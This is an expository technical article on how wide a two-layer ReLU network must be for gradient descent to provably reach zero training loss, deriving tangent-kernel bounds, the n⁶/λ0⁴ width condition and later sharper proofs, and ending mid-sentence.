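# How wide a neural network must be for gradient descent to provably reach zero training loss, and how normalisation changes the requirement

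## The question, the network and the quantities that matter

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples close to given targets, and the training loss measures the remaining error. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Since 2018 researchers have proved that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero if the network is wide enough, where width means the number of hidden units, the simple computing elements between input and output. The first proofs required extremely large widths, which later proofs greatly reduced. Normalisation, a group of techniques that rescale the signals or weights inside a network, may lower the requirement further. *Optimization Theory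 for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (Dukler, Gu and Montúfar, 2020) proves convergence for a network with one such technique and reports a significantly smaller width requirement.

It is not obvious that gradient descent should succeed on a neural network, because the loss is not convex. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the bottom. On a non-convex loss, a downhill path can end in a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but well above the best value. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied training one small network to imitate another, with the loss averaged over Gaussian inputs. They proved, with computer assistance, that bad local minima exist for networks of 6 to 20 units. They also ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of network sizes up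 to 20. When the two networks were the same size, many runs got stuck, and more did as the networks grew. Giving the trained network one extra unit made this much rarer, and with two or more extra units they found no bad minima.

Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that finding the best weights for a small two-layer network is NP-hard even when the inputs have only two coordinates, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their result concerns networks with fewer hidden units than training examples. With at least as many units as examples, weights that fit the data exactly always exist (provided no input appears twice with different targets), but this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find them.

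In practice it does find them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. A network with a single hidden layer of 512 units still reached 99.34% accuracy on the training set, and several larger networks reached 100%. Accuracy on new images was about 10%, no better than guessing. Because the random labels had no relation to the images, the ease of training cannot depend on such a relation. The width theorems concern only the fit to the training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses why the same networks predict well when the labels are real.

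One family of explanations lets the number of units grow without limit. If the initial units densely cover the space of possible weights, continuous-time gradient descent can converge only to global minimisers. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends this result to smoother units and to a single attention layer. But no finite set of units covers the space densely, so finding how many units to use requires a different kind of proof.

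### The network and its training

Most of that work starts from the same small network, which Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, analysed:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_k σ(w_k·x), with k running from 1 to m.

Here x is an input with d coordinates, m is the width, and each hidden unit k has a weight vector w_k and an output sign a_k. The function σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so a unit is active on x when w_k·x is positive. Given n examples with inputs x_i and targets y_i, the squared loss is

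L = ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)².

The vector of differences f(x_i) − y_i is the residual.

Du and colleagues draw every coordinate of every w_k from a standard normal distribution and set each a_k to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes only the w_k. (Training the a_k with the w_k fixed would make the problem convex and remove the difficulty.) A sum of m terms with random signs grows like √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the outputs from growing with the width. If the targets are bounded, the squared length of the initial residual is then of order n whatever the width.

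Gradient descent replaces each w_k by w_k − η ∂L/∂w_k, where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit as η goes to zero, in which the weights move continuously according to dw_k/dt = −∂L/∂w_k. Proofs usually treat the flow first because the algebra is simpler, then bound the extra error from finite steps.

Some draws of the random initial weights are bad for training. For example, every unit might be inactive on some input, and then that input contributes no gradient; for any one input this has probability 2^(−m). The theorems therefore hold "with probability at least 1−δ" over the draw of the initial weights, with the data held fixed, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance. A smaller δ requires a wider network, and in the theorem of Du and colleagues the required width grows in proportion to 1/δ³.

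### The tangent kernel, by hand

The paths of the weights are hard to follow. The predictions are easier, since the squared loss is convex as a function of the outputs even though it is not convex as a function of the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, built a general theory on this observation. Write u_i for the current prediction on x_i. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes it at the rate

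du_i/dt = Σ H_ij (y_j − u_j), with j running over all n examples,

where H_ij is the inner product between the gradient of f(x_i) and the gradient of f(x_j), both taken with respect to the weights. The n-by-n matrix H is the tangent kernel. Its entries record how far a step that corrects the error on one example also moves the prediction on another.

For the ReLU network the entries are simple. The gradient of f(x) with respect to w_k is a_k x/√m if unit k is active on x, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the gradients for x and x′ and adding over the units gives

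H(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the share of units active on both x and x′).

Take two inputs of length one at an angle θ. Each has inner product 1 with itself and activates half of all random units, so in a very wide network the diagonal entries are ½. Off the diagonal, x·x′ = cos θ. A unit is active on both inputs if its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of each, and in the plane of the two inputs such directions fill an angle of π − θ out of 2π. The off-diagonal entry is therefore

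h = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π),

which is the closed form that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, use for any pair of unit-length inputs. A matrix with ½ on the diagonal and h off it has eigenvalues ½ + h and ½ − h.

| Angle between the inputs | h | ½ + h | ½ − h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
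| 60° | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10° | 0.465 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| 1° | 0.497 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The eigenvalues determine how fast the errors shrink. While the kernel stays fixed, the average of the two errors decays like e^(−(½+h)t) and the difference between them like e^(−(½−h)t). At 10 degrees, the average error falls by a factor of e in about one unit of time, while the difference takes about 29. The network is slow to give the two inputs different values because nearly the same units are active on both, so raising one output also raises the other. For small angles, ½ − h is close to θ/(2π), so halving the angle roughly halves the rate at which the difference decays.

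With n inputs there are n eigenvalues, and the part of the residual along each eigenvector decays like e^(−λt), where λ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue (Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal, 2019, *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets*). The width theorems use λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, which has exact probabilities in place of shares of units. λ0 gives the decay rate for the worst possible targets. Real targets are often easier to fit. Arora and colleagues found that the true labels of two-class subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR align with the eigenvectors of large eigenvalues far better than random labels do, which explains why random labels take longer to fit. A guarantee for arbitrary targets still has to use λ0.

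A finite network's kernel only approximates this one, and it changes during training as units switch on and off. Convergence proofs require the network to be wide enough that neither effect can push the kernel's smallest eigenvalue near zero.

### What makes λ0 small

Du and colleagues proved that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. A unit switches on or off for input x_i when its weight vector w crosses the plane w·x_i = 0. If no two inputs are parallel, these planes are all different, so at some point on the plane of x_i, a small movement of w switches the unit for x_i and for no other input. The gradient for x_i jumps there and the other gradients do not, so it cannot be a linear combination of them. The gradients are therefore linearly independent, and the kernel has no zero eigenvalue.

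The condition is nearly unavoidable. The network has no bias terms, so f(2x) = 2f(x) at every width, and it cannot fit arbitrary targets for two inputs that point in the same direction. Opposite inputs also count as parallel. A single opposite pair does not make the kernel singular, because h is zero at 180 degrees, but any d + 1 such pairs together do.

Even when λ0 is positive, it can be very small, and the early width bounds contain a factor of 1/λ0⁴. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) relates the eigenvalue to the distances between inputs. If the inputs have unit length and each is at least s away from every other input and from that other input's mirror image, then, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order s²/d³ and at most of order the distance between the closest two inputs.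 The paper's kernel includes the gradients with respect to the output weights, which can only raise the eigenvalue, so the upper bound also applies to λ0. This bound agrees with the two-input calculation, where the eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to the angle between the inputs.

The input dimension d affects the smallest eigenvalue because it determines how crowded the inputs are. For n random points on a sphere, Karhadkar and colleagues place this eigenvalue between n^(−4/(d−1)) and n^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms. For a thousand points in three dimensions, these powers are a millionth and a thousandth. For the same number of points in 50 dimensions, both exceed one half, so crowding hardly matters. Real images seem to be reasonably well separated. In a random sample of 10,000 CIFAR10 images, Panigrahi and colleagues measured a separation s of at least 0.1 after preprocessing. Their lower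 bound on the eigenvalue for ReLU, of order s^1.5 up to logarithms, does not shrink like a power of n. This result depends on the kink in the ReLU. For tanh, which is smooth, they showed that the smallest eigenvalue falls faster than any power of n when the data span very few dimensions.

### Sufficient width, necessary width and a running example

Width bounds are hard to judge as formulas, so it helps to evaluate them on one data set, with n = 1,000 inputs of length one, d = 50 coordinates and λ0 = 0.1, dropping constants and logarithms. Every diagonal entry of the kernel is ½, so the average eigenvalue is ½ and λ0 cannot exceed it. The value 0.1 is about right for random directions. With ρ = x·x′, the kernel's closed form expands as ρ/4 + ρ²/(2π) + ρ⁴/(12π) + …. The first term has rank 50 and adds nothing to the smallest of the 1,000 eigenvalues. The second has rank at most 1,275, barely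 more than n, and adds very little. The remaining terms add about 0.09 to the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere, which is why λ0 is close to 0.1. Because the constants are dropped, only differences of an order of magnitude or more between two bounds mean much.

The theorem of Du and colleagues requires a width of order n⁶/λ0⁴, ignoring its dependence on δ. It guarantees linear convergence, meaning that each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ0/2. In the running example, the required width is 10²² hidden units.

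That is a sufficient width. The theorem guarantees success above it, up to the failure probability, but doesn't cover narrower networks, which may also train perfectly well. A necessary width is one below which training must fail, at least for some data, and proving that takes a separate argument. The exponent 6 comes from the inequalities in one proof, and Du and colleagues expected sharper tools to lower it. In the running example, 1,000 units are enough for an exact fit to exist, by the observation of Froese and Hertrich. Later work has tried to close the gap between 10³ and 10²².

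The number of units also differs from the number of parameters. A hidden layer of m units on d-dimensional inputs has about m times d weights, so 10²² units here mean 5 × 10²³ parameters. A network can be over-parametrised, meaning that it has more than the fit requires, by one count but not the other. The 512-unit network of Zhang and colleagues had about 1.2 million parameters, or 24 for every training image, but only one hidden unit for every 98 images. Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters, or 2,050 in the running example, that can represent any labelling of n points, though the construction does not show that gradient descent would find the weights.

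### Three kinds of normalisation

Batch normalisation, from *Batch Normalization* (2015), shifts and rescales the input to each hidden unit using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of training examples. Layer normalisation, from *Layer Normalization* (2016), computes these statistics over all the units in a layer, separately for each example. Weight normalisation, from *Weight Normalization* (2016), writes each weight vector as a trainable length times a direction, w = g v/‖v‖, and does not normalise the inputs to the units.

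With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier of 2015 matched its earlier performance in 7% of the training steps. Researchers still debate why it helps, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). Weight normalisation is the easiest of the three methods to analyse, because it does not make the output on one example depend on the others in a batch. Dukler and colleagues apply it to the same two-layer ReLU network with the same squared loss, so their width bound can be compared with the bounds for un-normalised networks on the same data.

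## How the convergence proof works and where the width enters

Written in terms of the residual r, the equation for the predictions becomes

dr/dt = −H(t) r,

where H(t) is the tangent kernel at time t. Du and colleagues prove that, in a wide enough network, the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ0/2 throughout training. They allow it to fall below λ0 by λ0/4 because the initial weights are random, and by another λ0/4 because the weights move. The allowance for randomness leads to a mild condition on the width. The allowance for movement leads to the factor n⁶.

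### The residual decays while the kernel has no small eigenvalue

Under gradient flow the squared length of the residual changes at the rate

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 rᵀH(t) r.

For a symmetric matrix, rᵀHr is at least the smallest eigenvalue times ‖r‖². If that eigenvalue is at least λ0/2, the squared residual falls at a rate of at least λ0‖r‖², and therefore

‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ0 t) ‖r(0)‖².

In the running example, with λ0 = 0.1, the squared residual falls by a factor of e in 10 units of time and by a factor of a million in about 138. This step does not use the shape of the loss as a function of the weights, so it does not have to rule out local minima. It requires the eigenvalue bound to hold at every moment up to t.

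The proof obtains that bound by comparing H(t) with the infinite-width kernel, whose smallest eigenvalue is λ0. By Weyl's inequality, changing a symmetric matrix by E moves its smallest eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖, the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector. The bound therefore holds if each of the two changes has spectral norm below λ0/4.

### The kernel at the start of training

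Each entry of H(0) is x_i·x_j times the share of units that are active on both inputs. The units are independent, so this share behaves like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin, and it typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√m. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it differs by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). So with probability at least 1−δ, all n² entries are within order √(log(n/δ)/m) of their infinite-width values.

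An n-by-n matrix whose entries are all smaller than ε has a spectral norm of at most nε. The difference between H(0) and the infinite-width kernel is therefore at most of order n√(log(n/δ)/m). Requiring this to be below λ0/4 gives the concentration condition,

m ≥ C (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ),

where C stands for a constant. The failure probability enters only through a logarithm, because the probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls exponentially with m. In the running example n²/λ0² is 10⁸, far below the 10²² units that the full theorem demands.

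### How far each unit moves

The weight vector of unit k moves at the velocity

dw_k/dt = −(a_k/√m) Σ r_i x_i, summed over the inputs on which the unit is active.

Since the inputs have length one, its speed is at most the sum of all n absolute errors divided by √m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that sum is at most √n‖r‖. If the residual decays as in the first step, its length at time s is at most e^(−λ0 s/2)‖r(0)‖, and integrating the speed over all time gives

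‖w_k(t) − w_k(0)‖ ≤ 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ0).

(The lemma for this case in the paper lacks the factor 2, because its proof applies the decay rate of the squared residual to the residual itself. Only a constant changes.)

The bound holds however long training runs, because the weights move at an exponentially decaying speed and so cover only a finite distance. The required width therefore does not depend on how small the final loss has to be. Earlier in 2018, Li and Liang had shown that most activations never change when a wide two-layer ReLU network trains. But as Du and colleagues point out, the width in that theorem grows with the desired accuracy, so reaching zero loss would require an infinitely wide network.

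Because of the factor 1/√m, each unit moves less in a wider network, but the output can still change by an amount that does not shrink with the width. The network multiplies each unit's contribution by 1/√m, so a unit that moves by about 1/√m changes the output by about 1/m. If m such changes are in the same direction, they add up to order one. In this regime, which researchers call lazy training, the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linearisation around the initial weights.

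In the running example, the initial residual has a length of about √n, or 32, so the movement bound is about 10⁴/√m with constants dropped. At the width of 10⁸ from the concentration condition, this allows each weight vector to move by about 1. The vectors have a length of about 7, so such a movement could switch a large share of the activations. The kernel might then change completely, so a separate condition has to rule this out.

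### How far the kernel can drift

The kernel entry for two inputs depends on the weights only through which units are active. Suppose no weight vector has moved more than R from its initial value. Then w_k·x_i has changed by at most R, so unit k can have switched on or off for x_i only if w_k(0)·x_i was between −R and R. Since w_k(0)·x_i has a standard normal distribution, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, the probability that a given unit can switch for a given input is at most 0.8R.

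This count of units that can switch depends only on the initial weights, so it covers every position within the distance R at once. The proof needs this because the position that training reaches depends on the random initialisation, so a bound for a position fixed in advance would not apply to it.

A kernel entry can change only through units that switch for one of its two inputs, so its expected change is at most 1.6R. Adding over all n² entries gives an expected total change of at most 1.6n²R. To turn this into a statement about a single draw, Du and colleagues use Markov's inequality: a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1−δ the total change is therefore at most 1.6n²R/δ, and the spectral norm of a matrix never exceeds the sum of its absolute entries. Requiring this bound to stay below λ0/4 gives the allowed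 movement,

R = c δλ0/n², with c about 0.16.

If δ is treated as a constant, R is about 10⁻⁷ in the running example, so at most about one unit in twelve million can switch for any given input.

### The first-exit argument

Each of these steps relies on another. The residual decays if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above λ0/2, which holds if the weights stay within the distance R of their initial values. The weights stay that close if the residual decays fast enough to keep the bound on their movement below R. Assuming any one of these conditions throughout training would therefore assume the conclusion.

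The proof avoids this circularity by considering the first time a weight vector moves too far. Suppose the network is wide enough that the movement bound R′ is strictly smaller than R. Assume for contradiction that some weight vector eventually moves a distance R, and let t₀ be the first time this happens. Up to t₀ every weight vector is within R of its start, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0/2 and the residual decays. The movement bound therefore applies up to t₀, so every weight vector has moved by at most R′. Since R′ is less than R, this contradicts the assumption that one of them has moved by R at t₀. Therefore no weight vector ever moves that far, and all three statements hold throughout training.

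The argument reduces the theorem to the inequality R′ < R. It works because the weights start at distance zero and move continuously, so they cannot get beyond R without passing through it. In *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Song and Yang (2019) likewise describe the actual movement as shrinking like 1/√m and the allowed movement as independent of m, so the required width is the point at which the actual movement falls below the allowed movement.

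### Deriving the factor n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³)

Putting in the two expressions, R′ < R becomes

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ0) < c δλ0/n².

Solving for m gives

m > (4/c²) · n⁵ ‖r(0)‖² / (λ0⁴ δ²).

It remains to bound the initial residual, whose squared length is of order n on average. Markov's inequality bounds ‖r(0)‖² by order n/δ, with probability at least 1−δ. This gives the drift condition,

m ≥ C n⁶/(λ0⁴ δ³).

The table lists the source of each factor. The width m affects the movement only through √m, so solving R′ < R for m squares every other factor.

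| Source | Factor in the required width |
|---|---|
| A unit's speed adds up the errors on n examples | n |
| Size of the initial residual, by Markov's inequality | n/δ |
| The weights keep moving for a time of about 1/λ0 | 1/λ0² |
| The drift bound adds up n² kernel entries | n⁴ |
| Markov's inequality for the units that can switch | 1/δ² |
| The kernel may lose only λ0/4 to drift | 1/λ0² |

In the running example, the condition is 10⁴/√m < 10⁻⁷, so m must exceed 10²², which is 10¹⁴ times the width the concentration condition requires. This calculation takes δ, the failure probability, as a constant. If δ is 1%, the factor 1/δ³ multiplies the required width by another million.

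Four of the six powers of n come from bounding the spectral norm of the kernel's change by the sum of its entries, which is a crude bound. Song and Yang compare this sum with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, which also bounds the spectral norm. The two are equal only when at most one entry is non-zero, and the sum is n times larger when the change is spread evenly over all n² entries. With the Frobenius norm and sharper tail bounds than Markov's inequality, the same framework needs only order n⁴/λ0⁴ units, up to logarithms.

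Du and colleagues also checked the mechanism in experiments with 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions and random Gaussian targets. They trained networks of several widths for 100 passes over the data with a fixed step size. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, a smaller share of activations differed from their initial state, and the largest distance moved by any weight vector was smaller. These trends agree with the proof but provide little evidence about the exponent 6, because no computer could train a network at the widths where the theorem applies.

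### Finite steps and training both layers

With gradient descent the weights jump, so a unit can switch in the middle of a step and the change in the predictions no longer follows the kernel exactly. For each input, Du and colleagues separate the units that start too close to the switching plane from all the others. The others cannot switch for that input, and they contribute what the kernel predicts. The units close to the plane contribute an error, which the proof bounds by counting them. The result for one step of size η is

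‖r(k+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + C₁ηn²R/δ + C₂ηn^1.5 R/δ + η²n²) ‖r(k)‖²,

where k now counts steps. The terms with R come from the units that might switch, and η²n² comes from overshooting. If R is a small enough multiple of δλ0/n² and η a small enough multiple of λ0/n², these terms together use up at most half of ηλ0, and the bracket is at most 1 − ηλ0/2.

For gradient descent, induction over the steps replaces the first-exit argument. If the residual has decayed up to step k, the step lengths form a geometric series, and the total movement is at most 4√n‖r(0)‖/(√mλ0). This is twice the bound for gradient flow, so the required width changes only by a constant factor. However, the guaranteed convergence is very slow. In the running example, the step size is about 10⁻⁷, and reducing the loss by a constant factor takes on the order of n²/λ0², or 10⁸, steps.

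The proof also extends to gradient flow on both layers. Training the output weights a_k adds a second matrix to the kernel. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot lower the kernel's smallest eigenvalue and can be left out of the proof's lower bound. The hidden-weight part of the kernel now contains the factors a_k², so the proof must also show that every a_k stays close to its starting value of +1 or −1. An output weight moves faster when its unit has a large output, and the largest initial output among m units and n inputs is of order √log(mn). The required width grows only by the factor log(m/δ).

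### Does the gradient flow exist?

The first-exit argument assumes that the weights follow a gradient flow path. This is not automatic for a ReLU network, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, give an example with one hidden unit and one training point. The network is f(x) = a σ(b₁x − b₂), and the input, the target and all three initial weights equal 1, so b₁x − b₂ starts at zero. If the derivative of the ReLU at zero is taken to be 0, the weights never move and the loss stays at 1. If it is taken to be 1, the unit switches on and the loss decays to zero. Both paths are limits of gradient flows for smooth approximations of the ReLU, so the gradient flow equation alone does not determine whether the loss decays.

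*Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues, 2021) proves that a ReLU network has a gradient flow, unique within a suitable class of paths, when the inputs follow a distribution with a bounded density. The loss is then an integral over inputs, which smooths out the jumps. A finite training set has no density, so the theorem does not cover the setting of Du and colleagues.

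This problem does not arise for gradient descent, because each step is computed from a formula that only needs a convention for the derivative at zero. Arora and colleagues define the gradient this way and note that practical implementations do the same. The theorem for finite steps therefore does not require a proof that the flow exists.

### A computer-checked proof for tanh

Smooth activations avoid the difficulty, and a computer has checked the entire argument for them. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote it with the help of AI in 76,600 lines of Lean 4, a language whose checker accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the definitions. The theorem covers two-layer networks whose activation is bounded and has a bounded derivative that does not change too abruptly. Tanh meets these conditions, as Lean also verifies, but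 ReLU does not.

The network has the usual factor 1/√m and trains both layers by gradient flow on the squared loss. Each unit also has a bias, a constant added to its input, which stays fixed during training. The initialisation is coupled, meaning that hidden units come in identical pairs with opposite output signs, so the network starts at exactly zero and r(0) = −y. If the width satisfies explicit concentration and drift conditions, then with probability at least 1−δ the flow exists, it is unique, and

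‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² e^(−λ0 t/2).

Here λ0 is defined for the tanh network and includes the gradients of both layers. The guaranteed rate is half that of Du and colleagues because the proof allows the smallest eigenvalue to fall to λ0/4.

The only assumption about the data is that λ0 is positive. Lean does not prove this for any particular distribution of initial weights, though earlier papers did for Gaussian weights when no two inputs are parallel. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because, if every unit started with zero weights and a zero bias, the kernel would consist of the inner products between the inputs and have a zero eigenvalue whenever n exceeds d.

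The drift condition in this theorem is of order n³‖y‖²/λ0⁴, which becomes n⁴/λ0⁴ when each target is of constant order. The improvement over n⁶ comes from the smooth activation and from coupling. When a weight vector moves by R, a smooth unit's contribution to each kernel entry changes by at most a constant times R, whatever the random draw. The kernel therefore changes in norm by at most order nR, and there are no rare switching events to bound with Markov's inequality. This raises the allowed movement from δλ0/n² to λ0/n. Coupling removes the random initial output and with it the last factor of 1/δ, so δ remains only in the logarithm of the concentration condition.

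A proof in Lean must state every constant, so the theorem gives specific widths. Zhu calculated them for random inputs on the unit sphere, with δ = 0.01 and ‖y‖² = n. The eigenvalues in the table come from ten draws of the inputs, and the widths range from the value for the median eigenvalue to the value for the smallest.

| | 16 inputs, 8 dimensions | 32 inputs, 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| λ0 | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
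| Width for concentration | 1.8 to 2.7 × 10⁸ | 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸ |
| Width for drift | 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The theorem therefore requires more than 10¹⁵ hidden units to fit 16 points. Much of this comes from the constant that formulas for the width usually leave out. For tanh and inputs of length one, the definitions in the Lean code give a drift condition of about 450,000 · n³‖y‖²/λ0⁴. Without the constant, 16 points would need about 10¹⁰ units. The widths in the running example also omit such constants, so they can be far smaller than the widths a theorem requires.

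### What the formal proof had to spell out

Lean requires several steps that written proofs leave to the reader. The concentration step uses the matrix Bernstein inequality, a version of Hoeffding's approach that bounds a sum of random matrices directly. Zhu had to prove it from an older theorem of Lieb about matrix functions, because Lean's mathematical library contained neither. Lean also requires a proof that the event that the initial weights are good has a well-defined probability.

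To prove that the flow exists, Zhu first modified the equation far from the starting point so that a standard theorem guarantees a solution. The movement bound then shows that this solution never reaches the modified region, so it also solves the original equation.

The circular dependence between decay, movement and drift caused the most serious gap. In the version Zhu first submitted for review, the theorem assumed the bound on each unit's movement. The final version derives this bound with a first-exit argument like the one above and makes no assumption about movement or drift.

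Zhu also found that the claim that wide networks stay close to their linearisation depends on how one measures the distance the weights move. The linearisation's error is at most half the size of the network's second derivative times the square of that distance. With the Euclidean distance over all weights, the second derivative is of order 1/√m and the distance does not grow with m, so the error shrinks like 1/√m. If distance is instead measured by the weight that moves most, the second derivative can be as large as order √m, because a small shift of every unit at once can have a large combined effect. If we assume only that this distance is of order one, the error bound grows with the width. But the theorem bounds the movement of each unit by order 1/√m, and squaring that and multiplying by √m gives an error of order 1/√m in this measure too.

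### A sharper variance bound for the concentration step

The matrix Bernstein inequality requires a bound on the variance of the random matrices, and the width it yields is roughly proportional to this bound. The standard bound assumes that every unit's contribution to the kernel is as large as possible. For tanh with n inputs of length one, this gives 4n², or 1,024 for 16 inputs. Zhu estimated the actual variance by simulation and found values between 16 and 26. The inequality also holds with the actual variance, a known refinement that Lean has now checked.

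In the concentration step, the standard bound requires about 400,000 units to bring the initial kernel within 0.3 of its average for 16 inputs. The sharper bound requires 7,500 to 11,200, a reduction by a factor of 36 to 53. For 32 inputs, the factor is 94 to 121. However, a deviation of 0.3 is too large to guarantee that an eigenvalue of 0.05 stays positive. At a deviation of λ0/2, the sharper bound lowers the width for 16 inputs from 33–61 million to 0.55–1.4 million. Lean checks the inequality, but these widths depend on the simulated variances.

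Song and Yang had already used the variance in this way for the ReLU kernel. Their concentration condition replaces n²/λ0² with β/λ0² + α/λ0, up to a logarithm, where β measures the variance of a single unit's contribution and α measures the largest deviation of that contribution from its average. This improves on the older condition only for data where β and α are both much smaller than n².

Zhu's convergence theorem does not yet use the sharper variance, and using it would not lower the theorem's required width. A network must satisfy both the concentration and drift conditions, and for 16 inputs the drift condition alone requires at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ units.

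## Sharper proofs for two-layer networks

The drift condition of Du and colleagues requires far more units than their concentration condition. Later proofs kept the standard scaling and closed much of this gap by using more accurate estimates, first of how many units can switch and then of how far the weights move collectively.

### Bounding every kernel entry at once

Song and Yang bound the change in each kernel entry separately, whereas Du and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to the kernel's total change. If no weight vector moves further than R, each unit can switch for a given pair of inputs with probability at most 1.6R, independently of the other units. Bernstein's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that is sharper for rare events, then shows that the share of units that can switch exceeds 3R with probability at most e^(−mR/10). So with probability at least 1 − n²e^(−mR/10),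 every kernel entry changes by at most 3R. Markov's inequality is too weak for this step, because a bound that held for all n² entries at once would be n²/δ times the average change in each entry.

The spectral norm of the change is then at most 3nR, and keeping this below λ0/4 gives an allowed movement of R = λ0/(12n), where the older proof had order δλ0/n². The inequality R′ < R becomes

2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ0) < λ0/(12n), or m > 576 n³‖r(0)‖²/λ0⁴.

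Bernstein's inequality also controls the random initial outputs, so ‖r(0)‖² is of order n up to logarithms, and the drift condition becomes

m ≥ C n⁴/λ0⁴, up to logarithms.

The probability bound also requires a minimum width, but only about n/λ0 units. In the running example, the allowed movement rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴, and the required width falls from 10²² to 10¹⁶. A power of log(1/δ) replaces the factor 1/δ³. The step size is still of order λ0/n², and the guaranteed training time is still about 10⁸ steps.

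### When n² is enough

The paper also circulates as *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound*. The quadratic width in that title, n², requires two extra conditions on the inputs.

One condition limits how strongly the errors on different examples can push a unit in the same direction. The gradient for a unit adds up the vectors r_i x_i over the inputs on which it is active. The older proof bounds the length of this sum by √n‖r‖, which is accurate only if the inputs are almost parallel. A better bound is √S‖r‖, where S is the largest eigenvalue, over all possible units, of the matrix of inner products between active inputs. S equals 1 for orthogonal inputs and can reach n for parallel ones. Using it lowers the requirement to n³S/λ0⁴. (Song and Yang define their version of S as the largest deviation of a unit's contribution from its average, but their proof uses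 it as a bound on the contribution itself.)

The other condition makes the kernel less sensitive to switching. An off-diagonal entry contains the factor x_i·x_j. If all these inner products are at most θ/√n in size, each off-diagonal entry changes by at most 3Rθ/√n, and the norm of the whole change is at most 3R√(n(1+θ²)), where it was 3Rn before. With both conditions the requirement is

m ≥ C n² S(S + θ²)/λ0⁴, up to logarithms.

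This is quadratic in n only if S and θ stay bounded as n grows. Orthogonal inputs keep them bounded, but n orthogonal inputs need at least n dimensions. If the input dimension d stays fixed, S and θ² both grow at least in proportion to n/d, and the exponent of n returns to 4. Das and Golikov (2019), in *Quadratic Number of Nodes Is Sufficient to Learn a Dataset*, make the same objection for the worst case, S = n and θ = √n.

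The conditions can still help on ordinary data. For 100 random inputs in 20 dimensions, Song and Yang drew 1,000 random units and found that no unit's contribution differed from the average by more than 6 in norm, although the general bound allows 100. If the inputs of the running example point in random directions, S is at most about 30 and the largest inner product is about 0.6, which makes θ about 19. The requirement is then about 10¹⁴ units.

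### Counting parameters and following the Jacobian

Song and Yang record two open questions, which they credit to Yin Tat Lee. The first is whether a width of order n is enough, and the second is whether the number of parameters, md, needs only to be of order n. The second question is natural because fitting n targets imposes n conditions on md adjustable numbers. In *Towards moderate overparameterization*, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) prove a bound on the number of parameters with n² in place of n.

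Their network has fixed output weights of size ‖y‖/√(mn), half positive and half negative. This is the standard scaling for targets of order one. They study the Jacobian J, the n × md matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. Since the kernel H equals JJᵀ, its smallest eigenvalue is σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of J.

The Jacobian gives a better bound on how far the weights travel. Under gradient flow, the vector of all weights moves at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, while the residual norm ‖r‖ falls at the rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. Because ‖Jᵀr‖ is at least σ‖r‖, the residual norm falls by at least σ for each unit of distance the weights move. The path length is therefore at most ‖r(0)‖/σ, which is of order √(n/λ0). In the running example this bound is 100, whereas combining the older bounds on the individual units would give 10,000.

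For a smooth activation, one whose slope changes at a bounded rate, the Jacobian changes by at most a constant times ‖X‖/√m for each unit of distance. Here X is the n-by-d matrix of inputs, and ‖X‖ is its spectral norm. The smallest singular value cannot change by more than the Jacobian does, so σ stays positive if

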